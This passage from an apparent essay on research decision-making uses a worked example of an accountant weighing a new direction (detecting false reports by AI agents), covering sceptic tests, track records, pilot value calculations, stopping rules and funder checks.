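The test measures how much the evidence changes the sceptic's odds, so the sceptic doesn't have to end up agreeing with the accountant. A sceptic who starts at 17 percent, the accountant's own figure without the private evidence, should reach 50 percent if the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the sceptic stops at 29 percent, the odds have only doubled, which implies a ratio of 2. Following Lewis, the accountant could give both judgments equal weight by taking the square root of 5 × 2, or about 3.2. Her estimate would fall to 39 percent, which is still enough for a pilot. If the sceptic moved only to 23 percent or less, her estimate would fall below 36 percent, which is too low for a pilot.

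One sceptic could easily be wrong, so a researcher should ask two or three separately, before they hear one another's answers. In Lewis's example, Adam says 80 percent and Beatrice and Charlie each privately think 40, so the average is 53 percent. But if Beatrice hears Adam first and moves halfway towards his figure, she reports 60 percent and the average rises to 60, because Adam's opinion has counted one and a half times.

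Sceptics may also react too little to her evidence. Conlon and colleagues found that people respond less to evidence that someone else collected, so she could give each sceptic some unsorted transcripts and let them look for the pattern themselves. If several informed people remain unconvinced, she shouldn't conclude that the whole field is biased against accountants, which is the kind of explanation Lewis calls suspiciously self-serving.

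### When telling the sceptic would give the edge away

The accountant can tell a sceptic about her files and still have them, but she cannot take back the pattern once she has shared it. If she needs to keep it private, she could choose a reader who has no use for it, such as a retired researcher or a funder's adviser, and ask them to promise confidentiality in writing. Her permission to use the files may still not allow her to show them, in which case she could describe only the overall pattern.

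She could also list the real finding with four invented ones that fraud files could plausibly show, and ask the sceptic how much each would change their mind. She would learn whether the finding matters to someone else without revealing which one is real. Someone with permission to read the files would have to confirm separately that the finding is true.

Third, she could show that she can predict something without explaining how. A colleague could collect agents' reports, check them against the logs and give her only the reports. If she picked out far more of the false ones than existing methods do, the sceptic would have good reason to take her seriously. This test takes longer than a conversation, so she may prefer to make it part of the pilot.

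Before going to this trouble, she should consider whether secrecy is worthwhile. If a better-equipped group could do the whole project after hearing one sentence, her edge is little more than the idea. She might keep it to herself for the credit, but the field would probably learn more, and sooner, if she told that group.

### Comparing past predictions with what happened

A researcher's record of past predictions shows how much to trust her current ones. Yudkowsky recommends betting real money, because a lost bet is hard to explain away. He once bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson, after they had ruled out 90 percent of the range where it might be. They found it in the remaining tenth, and he became much more willing to trust physicists' predictions of that kind.

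The accountant should look for predictions that she wrote down at the time, since she will remember her successes more easily than her failures. Suppose she finds 20 that she called 80 percent likely. If 12 or fewer came true, she was almost certainly overconfident, because someone whose 80 percent estimates were accurate would do that badly only about 3 percent of the time. Five predictions are too few, because even an accurate forecaster would get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

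The predictions also need to be about similar work. If she correctly forecast which clients' employees had lied, that supports her reading of the files but not her forecasts about experiments on AI agents. If she has no relevant record, she can start one by recording her predictions about the sceptics and the pilot.

### What a pilot is worth

A *pilot* is a short, small trial of a research direction, for which the researcher decides in advance what result would make them abandon the direction. Yudkowsky learned the value of a quick trial when he and his colleague Anna Salamon were trying to teach people to ignore sunk costs (money or effort they can't get back). Salamon wanted to find some volunteers and improvise a session. Yudkowsky expected that to fail and thought he would learn little from it, so they spent about two months preparing a script instead. The script failed badly when an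 experienced group leader tried it.

Suppose the accountant has two years. The popular direction would give her 3 units a year, or 6 in total. If the fraud records direction is sound, she expects 4 units a year from it, down from her original estimate of 6 a year. With a 50 percent chance that it is sound, committing to it for both years would yield 0.5 × 8 = 4 units on average. That is less than the 6 units from the popular direction, so she shouldn't commit to fraud records for both years.

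Now suppose she can run a one-month pilot that gives the right answer with probability a, whether the direction is sound or not. The pilot itself produces nothing. If it passes, she spends the other 23 months on fraud records, and if it fails, she spends them in the popular direction. She then expects

(23/12) × (0.5 × a × 4 + 0.5 × 3)

units. The first term in the brackets covers the cases where the direction is sound and the pilot passes. The second covers the half of all cases in which the pilot fails. When the pilot wrongly passes an unsound direction, she produces nothing.

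The pilot is worth running only if it is right at least about 82 percent of the time. If it is right 90 percent of the time, it gives her about 6.3 units. At 80 percent, it gives her about 5.9, slightly less than she would get by choosing the popular direction immediately.

A pilot that is 80 percent accurate would barely improve her prospects. If it passed, the direction would have an 80 percent chance of being sound, and she would expect 3.2 units a year from it instead of 3 from the popular direction. The pilot would pass only half the time, so her average gain over the remaining 23 months would be 0.19 units. That is less than the 0.25 units she would have expected from spending the pilot month on the popular direction.

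A 90 percent pilot is worthwhile only if she initially gives the direction at least a 36 percent chance of being sound, the limit she used in the earlier tests. If other people would have produced half of her popular work without her, even the 80 percent pilot is clearly worth running, because it would yield about 4.5 units, compared with 3 from the popular direction and 4 from committing outright.

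She has to design a pilot before she can estimate how accurate it is likely to be. She could ask a colleague to mix 40 false reports by AI agents with honest ones. Suppose a simple automated check catches half of the false reports, and her method would catch 70 percent if the direction is sound but no more than half if it is not. To pass, her method must catch at least 25 of the 40 and raise no more false alarms than the simple check. A sound direction would then pass 88 percent of the time and an unsound one 8 percent, so the pilot would be right about nine times in ten.

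With only 20 false reports, moving the pass mark by one changes the pass rates considerably. If she sets it at 12, a sound direction passes 89 percent of the time and an unsound one 25 percent, and she expects 5.9 units. If she sets it at 13, the rates fall to 77 and 13 percent, and she expects 6.1 units. The stricter mark is better because she loses 5.75 units of popular work when an unsound direction passes, but only 1.9 units when a sound one fails.

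These percentages account only for luck in which reports her colleague picks. The pilot could also mislead her because it is too small a version of the project. A method might need six months of refinement before it beats the simple check, or work on 40 tidy examples and fail on real logs. If she thinks either is likely, she should treat the pilot as less accurate than the percentages indicate.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

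So far she has committed to the full 23 months if the pilot passes. She can do better by planning a review after another six months. The table shows her expected units over two years, assuming the review always identifies an unsound direction and she then moves to the popular one.

| Plan | No later review | Review after six months on fraud records |
|---|---|---|
| Popular direction throughout | 6.00 | 6.00 |
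| Fraud records without a pilot | 4.00 | 6.25 |
| Pilot that is right 80% of the time | 5.94 | 6.37 |
| Pilot that is right 90% of the time | 6.33 | 6.54 |

The review makes the weaker pilot worth running, and even makes it reasonable to start on fraud records without a pilot. But it only helps if she actually stops. After seven months she will have built tools and perhaps written half a paper, and it will be easy to believe that one more experiment will produce the result. She should write down the stopping rule before she starts.

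For the pilot, the rule could be that she runs her method once, on the last day of the month, on the reports her colleague has picked, and starts in the popular direction the following week if it catches fewer than 25 of the 40 or raises too many false alarms. The rule should also cover what she may change, because if she can adjust the method after seeing the score and try again, an unsound direction gets several chances to pass.

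To set a rule for the longer project, she needs to estimate how soon a sound direction would produce a clear result. Suppose a sound direction has a 25 percent chance each month of giving her a first clear result, and an unsound one never gives her any. After she passes a 90 percent pilot, the odds that the direction is sound are 9 to 1, and each month without a clear result multiplies them by 0.75. After four such months, the probability that it is sound has fallen to 74 percent, just under the 75 percent she would need to choose fraud records for the rest of the period with no chance to reconsider.

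Stopping then would be too early, because one more month might settle the question in her favor, and she would then benefit for a year and a half. If she allows for this and counts unfinished work in a sound direction towards her 4 units a year, she should stop after nine months without a clear result, when the chance that the direction is sound is about 40 percent. If a sound direction had a 50 percent chance of producing a first result in any month, she should stop after five months.

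The accountant shouldn't be the only person to decide what counts as a clear result. Yudkowsky says that a theory's advocates should be able to record their predictions before anyone tests it. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson partly agrees, but thinks advocates shouldn't have the final say, since they could always explain away a bad result. Their views still matter because they probably understand the theory best. The accountant could write the rule herself, then ask one of her sceptics whether a sound direction should pass it and an unsound one should fail.

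Aaronson also defends exploring before choosing a hypothesis. Yudkowsky advises startup founders not to show users a prototype until they have a prediction to test. Aaronson would show it early, because users might reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about, such as not being able to create an account. The accountant can leave room for this by spending the first week reading transcripts with no particular question in mind. She would fix only the end date before then, and write the pass mark when the week is over. Her colleague should withhold the 40 test reports until she has written it, so that she doesn't build the method around them.

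### What a funder can check

A funder can find out some things that the accountant cannot. It may have four other applicants who also say they are the only fraud specialist interested in AI agents. It may also have paid for a similar project that failed and never led to a publication. Sceptics who would be polite to the accountant may be blunt in a confidential reference. If she has applied before, the funder can also compare what she promised with what she did.

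Funders can also get evidence that is awkward for an applicant to arrange alone. They can have a lawyer read her permission to use the files, or have someone review the pattern in confidence. They can pay someone to prepare the 40 test reports and keep the answers. They know less than she does about how hard she will work and what else she could be doing, so they should ask her to put her predictions, the estimate of her alternative and the stopping rule in writing.

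The terms of the grant affect how honestly she will follow that rule. If her salary ends when the pilot fails, she has a strong incentive to conclude that it passed. A funder could instead guarantee her salary for the two years and let her move to the popular direction if the pilot fails.

A funder may also have good reason to pay for pilots that an applicant would turn down. At a 29 percent chance of soundness, a 90 percent pilot leaves the accountant with 5.84 units instead of 6, a loss of less than three weeks of popular work. A published result, even a negative one, could easily be worth that much to the field. Despite his modesty, Lewis accepts that a field in which everyone deferred to the consensus would stop making discoveries, and that it needs some people to work on ideas that are probably wrong.
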